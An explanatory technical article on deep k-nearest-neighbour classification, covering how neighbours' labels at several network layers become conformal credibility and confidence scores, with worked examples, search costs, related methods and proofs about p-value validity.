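# Deep k-nearest-neighbour classification: judging a prediction by its nearest training examples at several layers

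## Classifiers, nearest neighbours and conformal p-values

Deep k-nearest-neighbour classification (DkNN) is a method for judging how well the training data support a single prediction of a neural network. Papernot and McDaniel (2018) proposed it in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* for networks that are already trained. At each layer, it finds the k training examples whose representations are most similar to that of the new input, and counts how many have a label other than the one being considered. It then compares that count with the counts for labelled examples kept out of training. This comparison gives a credibility score, which is low when no label has much support in the training data, and a confidence score, which is high when every rival label has little support.

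A user could use such numbers to decide which predictions to accept and which to pass to a person. Whether the numbers are reliable enough for this depends on how the network represents its inputs, what counts as a neighbour, and which statistics turn a count of neighbours into a score.

### From an input to a softmax probability

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list. A common practice task is MNIST, a collection of grey-scale images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square. To a program such an image is a list of 784 numbers, and the possible labels are the digits 0 to 9. A deep neural network gets from the one to the other through a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the layer before it produced and computes a new list from it, so that a network with $l$ layers computes

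$$f(x) = f_{l-1}(\dots f_1(f_0(x))\dots).$$

An input's representation at a layer is the list that the layer produces for it. Papernot and McDaniel give the usual picture, in which early layers respond to simple shapes and colours, later ones to parts of objects, and the last to the class itself.

Each layer computes its output using adjustable numbers called weights, which start at random values. The training algorithm runs labelled examples through the network, measures the error of the output, calculates how each weight contributed to that error, and changes the weights slightly to reduce it. Ordinary training does not directly constrain the representations in the middle layers, so they take whatever form helps the last layer predict the correct labels.

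That last layer begins with one score per class, $z_1$ to $z_n$, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$\text{softmax probability of class } j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_n}}.$$

The formula gives little reason to read the largest of these numbers as the chance that the prediction is right, though people often do. If three classes have scores 7, 2 and 2, the first receives a softmax probability of about 0.987. Scores of −3, −8 and −8 give the same probability, because only the differences between scores matter. The calculation compares the classes with one another and does not take into account whether the training data contained anything like the input. Each score is also a weighted sum of the numbers in the preceding representation, so it can keep growing as the representation moves away from the boundary between two classes, far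 past the last training example on that side.

This matters most for an out-of-distribution input, one that comes from a different source or class than the training data. In *How to know when machine learning does not know*, Papernot and Frosst give the example of a digit classifier that receives letters in computer fonts. An image of the letter A can have the same size and format as an image of a 4, so the network processes it as usual. The ten digit probabilities must add up to 1, so some digit has to come first, possibly by a wide margin.

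An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model err. For instance, an attacker with access to a network's weights can take a photograph of a panda that the network labels correctly and calculate how to change each pixel to raise the score for "school bus". A change too faint for a person to notice may be enough to flip the label, while random noise of the same strength usually isn't. Papernot and McDaniel explain that each layer magnifies the change a little, until the picture's representation lies among those of school buses. They add that the wrong label often gets a higher softmax probability than the right label had on the original photograph.

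A low softmax probability is also hard to interpret. If two classes get equal probabilities, the input may be ambiguous, like a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, or the network may be extrapolating to something unfamiliar. Bayesian methods address this by putting a probability distribution over the weights instead of using single values, but exact calculation is infeasible for large networks and the approximations still take a lot of computation. DkNN keeps the weights as they are and compares the input with the training examples.

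### Neighbours and distances

The k-nearest-neighbour classifier is much older and simpler than deep learning. The user stores the labelled examples and chooses a number k and a measure of distance. Each new input then gets the most common label among the k stored examples closest to it. If k is 5 and the neighbours' labels are 3, 3, 8, 3 and 5, the predicted label is 3. The user can also see that two neighbours have different labels, and can inspect all five.

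The usual measure, as Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman (2014), in *Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbours*, note, is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers:

$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{(a_1-b_1)^2 + \dots + (a_m-b_m)^2}.$$

DkNN uses cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between the two lists when one draws them as arrows from the origin:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a_1b_1 + \dots + a_mb_m}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

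where $\lVert a\rVert$ is the length of arrow $a$. The two measures can pick different neighbours. The Euclidean distance from the point (1, 1) to (1, 0) is 1 and to (3, 3) about 2.8, so (1, 0) is the nearer. By cosine similarity (3, 3) wins, since it lies in exactly the same direction as (1, 1). For raw images, this means that multiplying every pixel by the same factor leaves the cosine unchanged.

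Neither measure works well on pixels. For example, a row of five pixels with a single bright stroke in the third is 0 0 1 0 0, and shifting the stroke one place gives 0 0 0 1 0. The two look the same to a person, but their Euclidean distance is about 1.41, while each is only 1 away from a blank row, so the blank counts as the closer match. The cosine similarity of the two strokes is 0, the lowest possible value for images without negative values. Handwriting often varies by such shifts, as well as in slant and thickness.

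There is a good argument that distances between learned representations are more informative than distances between pixels. The last layer separates the classes with a linear rule, roughly a flat cut through the space of representations. For that to work, training has to bring the examples of a class onto the same side of the cut however their pixels differ, and a network that labels shifted strokes correctly must at some point treat them alike. But the argument describes only a tendency, and no theorem guarantees it. Papernot and McDaniel concede that adversarial examples, and errors on images that were merely shifted, show that learned representations are less robust than researchers had expected.

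A network learns to keep the differences that separate its own classes, and it may discard the rest. A network trained on digits could in principle discard the features that distinguish an A from a 4. An A would then have 4s as its nearest neighbours, and classifying it as a 4 would look well supported. Earlier layers probably retain more of the original detail, which is one reason to look for neighbours at several layers and not only at the last.

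### Conformal prediction

Suppose 20 of an input's neighbours have a different label from the candidate being tested. Conformal prediction, a statistical framework from the late 1990s, provides a way to judge whether 20 is a lot by comparing it with other cases. The comparison uses a nonconformity score, which is any number that measures how badly an input paired with a candidate label fits the training data. In DkNN, the score is the number of neighbours whose label differs from the candidate, summed over the layers. The version of conformal prediction that DkNN uses compares this score with those of a calibration set, a group of labelled examples kept out of training, each scored with its true label.

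Suppose there are 100 calibration images, and 12 of them have a score at least as high as the new image's score when it is tried as a 3. The conformal p-value of the label 3 is then 0.12, meaning that 12 per cent of the calibration images fit their true labels no better than the new image fits a 3. When the same image is tried as an 8, only one calibration image might score at least as high, which would give a p-value of 0.01. Many versions count the new image as one of the group, which changes the figures slightly. Only the rank of the score matters, so doubling every score would leave each p-value unchanged.

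A test example's rank has a clear meaning if the calibration and test examples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable. Under exchangeability, a test example with its true label is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it will rarely be among the strangest few per cent, and a very low p-value is evidence against the label. In *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, Gammerman and Vovk (2008) assume independent draws, which they admit is a strong assumption, though much weaker than assuming a particular statistical model of the data.

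Exchangeability fails for letters, which do not come from the source that produced the digits, and for inputs that an attacker picks deliberately. The theory alone therefore does not guarantee that their p-values will be low. That depends on the nonconformity score, which the theory barely restricts. Papadopoulos, in *Inductive Conformal Prediction*, points out that one could give every example a score of 1. All p-values would then equal 1, which satisfies the guarantee but makes the output useless.

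The original version of conformal prediction has no separate calibration set. To test whether a new image is a 3, it adds the image to the training set with the label 3, refits the model on the enlarged set, scores every example in it, and ranks the new image's score among the rest. It repeats this for every other label and every new image. Ten labels and a thousand test images would require ten thousand rounds of training, which is impractical for a deep network.

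The inductive version, which Papadopoulos and others introduced in 2002, splits the labelled data once, into one part for training the model and another for calibration. Each new input then needs only one score per candidate label, which is compared with the stored calibration scores. The calibration examples no longer help to train the model, but Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the resulting loss of quality negligible, especially when the data set is large.

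### The work before 2018

DkNN draws on two lines of research that developed separately. The first is the work at Royal Holloway, University of London, that led to conformal prediction. *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 1998) described a classifier that gave a measure of the evidence along with each prediction. *Transduction with Confidence and Credibility* (Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk, 1999) improved the method and defined the two scores that DkNN would adopt, credibility and confidence. Its classifier was a support vector machine, which fits a boundary between two classes and assigns each training example a number that is large if the example fits badly. This number served as the nonconformity score. Credibility was the largest p-value over the candidate labels, and confidence was one minus the second largest.

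Confidence and credibility together can separate two situations that a middling softmax probability does not distinguish. Saunders and colleagues imagine an input whose correct label has a p-value of 0.3 and whose other label has a p-value of 0.05. Confidence is 95 per cent because the other label is nearly ruled out, but credibility is only 30 per cent because the example looks rather strange under either label. An ambiguous input with p-values of 0.6 and 0.5 has reasonable credibility but poor confidence. Saunders and colleagues suggest refusing predictions with low credibility, using a stricter threshold where mistakes are more serious.

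Proedrou, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2002), in *Transductive Confidence Machines for Pattern Recognition*, brought in nearest neighbours. For an example with a given label, their nonconformity score is

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{sum of distances to the } k \text{ nearest examples with the same label}}{\text{sum of distances to the } k \text{ nearest examples with other labels}}.$$

With k = 1, if the nearest 3 is at distance 2 and the nearest example of any other digit is an 8 at distance 4, the input scores 2/4 = 0.5 as a 3 and 4/2 = 2 as an 8. They too used the example of a letter among digits to explain low credibility. They measured distances directly between the inputs' attributes, such as normalised pixel values, without a network. DkNN searches for neighbours in the network's representations and counts their labels instead of taking a ratio of distances.

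The method's second source is *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods* (Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues, 1999), which proposed explaining a model's prediction by showing the user similar training cases, with the trained model itself supplying the measure of similarity. The proposal was intended for medicine. Keane and Kenny (2019) describe the system in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*. A small network predicted whether pneumonia patients would die, and the program retrieved the past patients whose hidden-layer activations were closest, in Euclidean distance, to the new patient's. A Korean group published a related scheme, also in 1999, but measured distance between the input features, weighting each by its importance to the network. One variant based each feature's weight on how much the prediction changed when that feature was set to zero.

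Showing a doctor a similar patient may be a good way to explain a model's prediction, but there was little evidence that it was. According to Keane and Kenny, Caruana's paper contained no user trials, and fewer than five of the papers they examined on pairing networks with retrieved cases adequately tested whether the cases helped people understand the model.

Papernot and McDaniel, who credit Caruana and colleagues with pioneering explanation by example, extended the search for neighbours from one hidden layer to every layer and also used the neighbours' labels for inductive conformal prediction. They offered the method as a defence against adversarial examples too, so it has to withstand adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. If an operator rejects every image of low credibility, an attacker who wants a photograph of the house number 3 to pass as an 8 can't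 succeed by fooling only the last layer, because the neighbours at the other layers would still be 3s. In an attack that Papernot and Frosst describe, the attacker finds the training image of an 8 whose representation at the first hidden layer is closest to that of the 3, then alters the photograph until its first-layer representation approaches that of the 8. Every later layer computes its output from the first, so the later representations tend to follow, and the neighbours there become 8s as well.

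## How neighbours' labels become credibility and confidence

Before DkNN classifies any new input, the user runs every training example through the trained network and stores its representation at each layer along with its label. For each calibration example, the program then finds the nearest training examples at every layer and counts those whose label differs from the calibration example's true label. It collects these counts in a list, $A$, to compare with the counts for each new input.

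Training examples would make a poor calibration set. Each one would be among its own nearest neighbours at every layer, and training has already adjusted the network's weights to fit it. It would therefore look better supported than a comparable new input.

### The steps for a new input

The program handles each new input $x$ in five steps.

1. It runs $x$ through the network and records the representation at each of the $l$ layers.
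2. At each layer $\lambda$, it finds the $k$ training examples with the closest representations and puts their labels in a list, $\Omega_\lambda(x)$. Repeated labels stay in the list, and a training example that is close at three layers counts three times.
3. For each candidate label $j$, it counts the neighbours with any other label to get the nonconformity score:

   $$\alpha(x,j)=\sum_{\lambda=1}^{l}\left|\{i\in\Omega_\lambda(x): i\neq j\}\right|.$$

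4. It turns each score into a conformal p-value, the share of calibration scores that are at least as high:

   $$p_j(x)=\frac{\left|\{\alpha\in A:\alpha\ge\alpha(x,j)\}\right|}{|A|}.$$

5. It predicts the label with the largest p-value. That p-value is the credibility, and one minus the second-largest p-value is the confidence.

The fraction in step 4 leaves out the new input itself, a detail that matters for what anyone can prove about the scores.

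These steps don't use the softmax probabilities. DkNN uses the last layer only as one more representation with its own neighbours, so its label can differ from the network's. According to Papernot and Frosst, this typically happens when the network's label was wrong or uncertain.

DkNN predicts the label that wins a plain vote in which every layer has $k$ votes. An input has $lk$ neighbours in all, and if $n_j$ of them have the label $j$, then $\alpha(x,j)=lk-n_j$. The label with the most neighbours therefore has the lowest nonconformity score, so no other label can have a larger p-value. The open-source Python library scio, which began at the French company Thales and was first released in July 2025, includes a current implementation of DkNN, and its documentation also describes the original method as equivalent to counting neighbours by class. The calibration set determines the credibility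 and confidence reported with the label, but it affects the label itself only when two p-values tie, which Papernot and McDaniel report is uncommon in practice.

### A worked example

Suppose a network with four layers sorts handwritten digits into three classes, 3, 5 and 6, and $k$ is 5. A new image has these neighbours:

| Layer | Labels of the five nearest | 3s | 5s | 6s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
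| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 5, 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 6, 6, 5, 5, 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5, 5, 5, 6, 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| All | | 2 | 12 | 6 |

In the early layers the image most resembles a 6, while in the last layer all its neighbours are 5s. Of the 20 neighbours across all layers, 12 are 5s, so the nonconformity score of the label 5 is 20 − 12 = 8. The label 6 scores 14 and the label 3 scores 18.

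Whether 8 is a high score depends on the calibration set. Suppose the set has 19 images whose scores, computed with their true labels, are eight 0s, four 1s, three 2s, a 4, a 6, a 9 and a 15. For most of these images, almost all the neighbours share the image's true label, and only the image that scored 15 fits very poorly with its neighbours.

| Candidate label | Nonconformity score | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value |
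|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 9 and 15 | 2/19 ≈ 0.11 |
| 6 | 14 | 15 | 1/19 ≈ 0.05 |
| 3 | 18 | none | 0 |

The prediction is 5, with credibility 0.11 and confidence 1 − 1/19 ≈ 0.95.

If all 20 neighbours of another image are 6s, the label 6 has a nonconformity score of 0. All 19 calibration scores are at least that high, so the prediction's credibility is 1. The other two labels score 20 and have p-values of 0, so confidence is also 1. A credibility of 1 is common here, since eight of the 19 calibration images would get the same p-value for their own labels. Credibility also doesn't depend on how far away the neighbours are, because DkNN uses only their labels. Every input has $k$ nearest neighbours at each layer, even one far from all the training data.

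Credibility falls quickly when even a few neighbours have labels that differ from the prediction. With one such neighbour out of 20, the p-value drops to 11/19, or 0.58, and with two it drops to 0.37. An image with 18 of 20 neighbours sharing the predicted label is probably an easy case, so a user who read 0.37 as the probability that the label is right would badly underestimate that probability.

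Both scores also describe how a prediction set shrinks as the error level rises. The set contains all labels whose p-value exceeds that level. For the image with mixed neighbours, the set is {5, 6} at an error level of 0.04, {5} at 0.08 and empty at 0.2. Confidence is one minus the error level at which the set shrinks to a single label, and credibility is the level at which that label drops out too.

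### High confidence with low credibility

The example image has a confidence of 0.95 and a credibility of 0.11. As in the case Saunders and colleagues imagined, the other labels fit very badly, but the predicted label does not fit well either. If the image shows one of the three digits, 5 is the best-supported guess. But it may be a letter, a badly written digit, or a 6 that someone has altered to pass as a 5, and the high confidence does not rule out any of these.

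High confidence is also much easier to get in DkNN than it sounds. The labels share a fixed number of votes, so the runner-up cannot have more than half of them. In the example, this means at most 10 votes out of 20 and a nonconformity score of at least 10. Only one calibration score is that high, so the second-largest p-value cannot exceed 1/19, and confidence cannot fall below 0.95 for any image. Even if an image's neighbours split 7, 7 and 6 among the three classes, all three labels have a p-value of 1/19, so the prediction has a confidence of 0.95 and a credibility of 0.05.

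The same argument works for any $k$ and any number of layers. Confidence is at least one minus the share of calibration examples for which half or more of the neighbours have a label other than the true one. That share is small if the network is accurate and its layers mostly agree, but it can be large if the early layers mix the classes. Papernot and McDaniel measured high confidence on a large majority of inputs and concluded that the runner-up label was unlikely to be correct. This lower bound may explain much of the high confidence they measured. They focused their evaluation on credibility, which varied among both ordinary and unfamiliar inputs.

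This also makes it harder to tell an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one, which the two scores were supposed to do. Saunders and colleagues could recognise an ambiguous input by its low confidence, because both its labels had fairly high p-values. In DkNN, two labels can't both have nearly all the neighbours. An image halfway between a 5 and a 6 splits the vote, which lowers the p-values of both labels. It usually gets low credibility and high confidence, just like an image that resembles nothing in the training data.

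A user has to look at the neighbours themselves to tell these cases apart. An even split between two classes at every layer suggests an ambiguous input, and a scatter over many classes suggests an unfamiliar one. The example's change from 6s in the early layers to 5s in the late ones is what one would expect when a slight alteration grows as it passes through the network.

### Choosing k, the distance and the calibration set

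Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on MNIST and two harder data sets: SVHN, which has colour photographs of house numbers from Google Street View, and GTSRB, which has photographs of traffic signs in 43 classes. The small networks had three convolutional layers, which slide the same filters over the whole image, followed by one fully connected layer for the digits or two for the signs. DkNN used every layer. A grid search, which tries out combinations of settings, led to $k=75$, so each prediction draws on 300 neighbours for digits and 375 for signs.

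A very small $k$ makes the vote depend on a few training images, some of which may be mislabelled, while a very large $k$ brings in images that are not very similar. If $k$ exceeds the number of training examples in a rare class, even a perfect example of that class must have neighbours with other labels. The scio tutorial *Inferring with Confidence* gives a rule of thumb that sets $k$ to the number of reference examples to the power 0.4. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST this is about 81, close to the 75 that the grid search found. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the rule is for a score that uses the distances to the neighbours and ignores their labels.

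The calibration set had 750 images for the two digit tasks and 850 for the traffic signs, all from test data that the evaluation did not use. A larger set gives finer p-values, with steps of about 0.0013 for 750 images compared with 0.05 in the example with 19, but it leaves fewer images for training or testing. DkNN also pools the calibration scores of all classes, so the score for labelling an image a stop sign is compared with the scores of calibration images of all signs. If some signs are harder to recognise than others, their true labels will tend to get lower p-values. scio has an option to compare each candidate label only with calibration examples of the same class. With 850 images and 43 classes, that would leave about 20 per class on average, and the p-values would be about as coarse as in the example with 19.

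Cosine similarity ignores the length of a representation, so DkNN loses any information the length might carry about whether an input is unfamiliar. The implementation in scio uses Euclidean distance by default, so it can find different neighbours than a version of DkNN that uses cosine similarity, and give the same input different scores.

### Storing and searching the representations

The simplest way to find the nearest neighbours is to compare the input with every stored example. Some exact methods avoid this by sorting the examples into a tree, but they stop saving time when the representations are long. *Mitigating Noisy Supervision Using Synthetic Samples with Soft Labels* (2024), which also uses neighbours among learned representations, reports that the search time for one kind of tree is proportional to $2^d\log N$, where $N$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the number of values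 representing each one. In the last hidden layer of a common image network, $d$ is 512.

Papernot and McDaniel instead use locality-sensitive hashing, which gives similar representations a high chance of landing in the same group. They chose an algorithm by Andoni and colleagues suited to cosine similarity. A simpler scheme based on the same principle cuts the space with random planes through the origin and records which side of each plane a representation lies on. Two representations separated by an angle of $\theta$ degrees fall on the same side of a random plane with probability $1-\theta/180$. With 12 planes, a training example 10 degrees from the input is on the same side of every plane about half the time, while an example 60 degrees away is on the same side of every plane less than 1 per cent of the time.

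One set of planes can separate the input from some close examples, so the program can use ten independent sets and collect every training example that matches the input in at least one. This finds 99.9 per cent of the examples 10 degrees from the input, but only about 7 per cent of those at 60 degrees. The program then calculates exact similarities for only the collected examples.

A newer option is HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), which links each stored representation to others nearby in a graph with several levels. The search starts at an entry point on the top level, repeatedly moves to the linked point closest to the input, and drops down a level when no linked point is closer.

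Either method can miss a true neighbour, and the usual measure of quality is the share of the true $k$ nearest neighbours that the search returns. DkNN can tolerate some misses, because replacing a neighbour with a slightly more distant one of the same label leaves the count unchanged. The calibration examples should go through the same approximate search, so that its errors affect both the test input's score and the calibration scores it is compared with.

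Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, work out how the costs of DkNN grow. For $N$ training examples, $L$ layers, representations of $d$ numbers and $H$ hash tables, memory grows with $NL(d+H)$, and the time to build the tables with $NLHd\log d$. The extra time for each new input, beyond running the network, grows with

$$L\,(Hd\log d + sd + s\log k),$$

where $s$ is the number of candidates that need an exact comparison. The size of the training set enters the last formula only through $s$, which tends to grow with it unless the user makes the groups smaller. These are growth rates and not timings, but simple arithmetic gives an idea of the scale.

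Papernot and McDaniel's MNIST network represents each image with 12,544 numbers at the first layer, 3,200 at the second, 128 at the third and 10 at the last. At four bytes per number, the representations of 60,000 training images take up about 3.8 gigabytes, nearly four fifths of it for the first layer. That is roughly 80 times the size of the images themselves. A graphics processor that reads 600 gigabytes a second could read them all in about 6 milliseconds, so a data set of this size barely needs approximate search. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022), on finding unfamiliar objects in street scenes, used exact search on a single consumer graphics card.

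Memory becomes the harder problem for large networks. ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, has about 1.28 million training images, and the first layer of a common 50-layer network turns each into about 800,000 numbers. Storing that layer's output for every image would take about 4 terabytes, while the last hidden layer, with 2,048 numbers per image, needs only about 10 gigabytes. Papernot and McDaniel used only the last hidden layer when they looked up neighbours for a network trained on ImageNet. The number of examples alone need not be an obstacle. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) discusses whether DkNN can handle large data sets and cites a system by Dubey and colleagues that runs approximate searches over more than a billion images.

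*Far Away in the Deep Space* reports that storing only a sample of the representations works well if the sample is large enough. Kroeger and Bindschaedler group the training representations at each layer into clusters and keep only the cluster centres. This takes orders of magnitude less storage than DkNN but loses the individual neighbours. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) uses a single layer and can compress its representations while keeping at least 95 per cent of their variance. Its nonconformity score is a ratio of distances, much like the one Proedrou and colleagues used in 2002. *DANCE* (2026) replaces DkNN's count with the position at which a label first appears in the list of neighbours. For the first layer of the worked example, label 6 would score 1, label 5 would score 4 and label 3 would score 5. This score ignores later neighbours with the same label.

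### Accuracy compared with the plain network

Replacing the network's own prediction with the vote changes accuracy very little. Papernot and McDaniel report these figures:

| Data set | Network alone | DkNN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| SVHN | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| GTSRB | 93.4% | 93.6% |

The difference on MNIST is about nine images out of the 9,250 that remained after calibration. Gaps this small do not favour either method, because there is only one figure per method and no measure of how much it would vary between training runs. They suggest that a user can adopt DkNN for its scores without losing accuracy, at least on tasks of this size.

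The early layers have as many votes as the late ones but do not make the predictions worse, partly because the neighbours at the last layers tend to share one label. If all the neighbours at the last two of four layers are 5s, that label has 150 of the 300 votes, and no other label can do better than tie. The votes from the early layers are usually spread over several classes, so another label rarely comes close. The early layers can still lower the credibility a good deal, as in the worked example, where almost all the neighbours with a different label came from the first two layers.

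*DNN or k-NN* (2018) compared networks' softmax probabilities with the votes of each input's 30 nearest training examples in the networks' representations. The paper found what it calls initial evidence that a network which generalises well classifies new inputs according to their nearest neighbours in the training set.

### Training a network for the vote

DkNN takes a vote among representations that the network learned for another purpose, to make its softmax output correct. Card, Zhang and Smith (2019), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, train the network for the vote itself. They remove the softmax function and let every training example vote for its own label, with a weight that shrinks with distance. If $h$ is the input's representation at the final layer and $h_i$ that of training example $i$, whose label is $y_i$, the probability of label $j$ is

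$$P(j\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i=j} w(h,h_i)}{\sum_{i} w(h,h_i)},\qquad w(h,h_i)=e^{-\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2}.$$

An example at distance 0 has a weight of 1, at distance 1 about 0.37, and at distance 2 about 0.02. Training favours placing examples of the same class close together, because this raises the probability of the correct label. An exact calculation would use the whole training set at every step, so during training each example receives votes only from the others in its minibatch, the small random group that the algorithm processes at once.

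Each training pass through the data took about 50 per cent longer than for an ordinary network of the same size. After training, the user needs to store only the final representation of each training example, and can choose how many numbers it has. Card and colleagues tried as few as two so that they could plot the training data directly, which slightly reduced accuracy on images of clothing. On eight of nine data sets, covering tables, images and text, accuracy at equal size was indistinguishable from that of the softmax network. The exception was Covertype, which involves predicting forest type from map data, where accuracy fell from 77.4 to 76.0 per cent.

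In the weighted version, the nonconformity score is the negative of the total weight of the training examples with the candidate label. This total is not divided by the weight of all examples, so the score is sensitive to distance. Suppose the only training examples with non-negligible weight are three examples labelled "trainer". Their total weight is about 2.3 if they are at a distance of 0.5 from the input, and about 0.0004 if they are at a distance of 3. The probability of "trainer" is close to 1 in both cases, because dividing by the weight of all examples cancels the difference. The nonconformity score is much higher at the greater distance, so credibility is lower. A count of labels, as in DkNN, would be the same at both distances.

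One case uses a data set of personal records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. For a 30-year-old cleaner with a capital gain of $99,999, the model predicted an income above the threshold with high probability. The five closest training examples all had that label and the same capital gain, but their weights ranged from 0.88 to 0.46. For a more typical person, all five weights were 0.999. The cleaner's prediction therefore had low credibility even though the nearest labels were unanimous, which seems right for such an unusual record.

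In a broader test, they left one of the seven forest types out of training, then tested the model on it. The mean credibility of these unfamiliar examples was 0.2, against 0.9 for a softmax network that based the score on its own probabilities. But the two models gave quite similar credibility scores when they were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested on pictures from another collection. The models also differ in both the network and the nonconformity score. On ordinary images of clothing, the two networks gave nearly identical results when both used probabilities for the score, so the gain on the forest data may come more from the distance-sensitive score than from the new way of training. None of these experiments included DkNN, so they don't show whether retraining a network gives better scores than counting labels at the layers of an existing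 one.

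## What can be proved about the scores

A user who rejects every prediction with a credibility of 0.05 or less will also reject some ordinary inputs. A short argument about ranks gives an upper limit on how many. The argument holds for any network, any $k$ and any measure of distance, as long as the calibration examples and the new input are exchangeable, but it needs a slightly different p-value from the one Papernot and McDaniel use.

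### The rank argument

Let $S_1,\dots,S_n$ be the nonconformity scores of the $n$ calibration examples with their true labels, and let $S_{n+1}$ be the score of a new input with its own true label. The user does not know that label, but the argument only requires that there is one. The p-value counts the new input as one of the group:

$$p=\frac{1+|\{i\le n: S_i\ge S_{n+1}\}|}{n+1}.$$

For any error level $\varepsilon$, this p-value is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The proof has four steps.

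1. The user settles on the network, the stored training examples and $k$ before looking at the calibration set, so the same rule turns every later example into a score. If the $n+1$ examples are exchangeable, their scores are too.
2. Let $m$ be $\varepsilon(n+1)$, rounded down. The p-value is at most $\varepsilon$ exactly when no more than $m$ of the $n+1$ scores, including $S_{n+1}$ itself, are at least as high as $S_{n+1}$. Call any score with this property extreme.
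3. No more than $m$ scores can be extreme. Every extreme score is at least as high as the lowest extreme one, and by definition no more than $m$ scores are that high.
4. Exchangeability makes the new example equally likely to have any of the $n+1$ scores. It therefore has an extreme one with probability at most $m/(n+1)$, which is at most $\varepsilon$.

With the 19 calibration images of the worked example and an error level of 0.1, $m$ is 2, so at most two of the 20 images (the 19 and the new one) can be extreme. The new image is among them at most one time in ten. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, calls the result "almost obvious". Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, connect it to permutation tests, an older statistical method that compares a result with those from reshuffled data.

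### Counting the new input

Papernot and McDaniel calculate a label's p-value by dividing the number of calibration scores at least as high as the label's score by $n$, without adding 1 to either number. The p-value is therefore 0 whenever the label's score exceeds every calibration score. If no two scores are equal, a true label has the highest of the $n+1$ scores with probability $1/(n+1)$. With 19 calibration images, one true label in 20 would get a p-value of 0, which should never happen if the p-value is valid.

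More generally, when there are no ties and $\varepsilon n$ is a whole number, the original p-value of a true label is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability

$$\frac{\varepsilon n+1}{n+1}=\varepsilon+\frac{1-\varepsilon}{n+1}.$$

At an error level of 0.1, this is 10.1 per cent with 750 calibration images and 14.3 per cent with 20. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) show in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* that without the correction, average coverage can fall short by up to $1/(n+1)$.

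Leaving out the extra 1 hardly matters with a calibration set of 750 and a threshold of 0.1, but it does matter at very low thresholds. A system that rejects only predictions with a credibility of 0 could still reject about 1,300 out of a million ordinary images. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, statisticians commonly left the extra 1 out of permutation tests too, until Phipson and Smyth pointed out in 2010 that this can produce far too many false positives.

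The correction changes the worked example as follows:

| Candidate label | Calibration scores at least as high | Original p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2/19 ≈ 0.11 | 3/20 = 0.15 |
| 6 | 1 | 1/19 ≈ 0.05 | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 |

The order of the labels stays the same, so the prediction is still 5. Credibility rises from 0.11 to 0.15, and confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.90. A corrected p-value can't be lower than $1/(n+1)$, which is 0.05 here and about 0.0013 with 750 images. Software that reports the original p-value $p$ needs no change, because the user can convert $p$ to $(np+1)/(n+1)$. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses the same adjustment.

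### Coverage and false alarms

A prediction set at error level $\varepsilon$ omits the true label only when that label's p-value is at most $\varepsilon$, so its coverage is at least $1-\varepsilon$. With the corrected p-values, the set in the worked example is {5, 6} at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, {5} at 0.1 and empty at 0.15. Below 0.05 it contains all three labels, because 19 calibration images are too few to exclude any label at those levels.

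Credibility is the largest p-value, so it is never below the true label's p-value. If credibility is at most $\varepsilon$, the true label's p-value must be too, which happens with probability at most $\varepsilon$ for an ordinary input. Rejecting every input with a credibility of 0.05 or less therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 5 per cent.

When the true label's p-value is at most $\varepsilon$, the user rejects the input if every other label's p-value is also at most $\varepsilon$, and otherwise accepts a prediction set that omits the true label. Together, these two outcomes have probability at most $\varepsilon$. If a threshold of 0.05 rejects 3 per cent of ordinary inputs, at most 2 per cent can be accepted with a prediction set that omits the true label.

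The false alarm limit can be loose, because credibility uses the best label for the new input but the true label for each calibration image. Bates and colleagues study outlier tests whose scores do not use labels. In DkNN, such a score could be the number of neighbours outside the most common class, for both calibration and new images. In the worked example, the calibration image with a score of 15 has only five neighbours with its true label. If the other 15 all share one wrong label, its label-free score is 5. Only one calibration image then scores at least 8, the new image's score, so the p-value is 2/20 = 0.10 instead of 0.15. This version would reject at least as many inputs under the same false alarm limit and would not need labelled calibration images.

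Most rejected inputs can be good even when the false alarm rate is low. Suppose a digit classifier receives 990 digits and 10 letters, and the user rejects at a threshold of 0.05. The user may reject up to about 50 digits, and if that many are rejected, at least five out of six rejections are mistakes, because at most 10 are letters.

Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, when it uses conformal p-values for outliers, limits the average proportion of ordinary inputs among the rejections. To keep this average to 10 per cent, the procedure finds the largest number $r$ such that $r$ of the 1,000 p-values are at most $0.1\,r/1000$, and rejects those inputs. With 750 calibration images no p-value is below 0.0013, so $r$ has to be at least 14, and ten letters on their own could never trigger a rejection.

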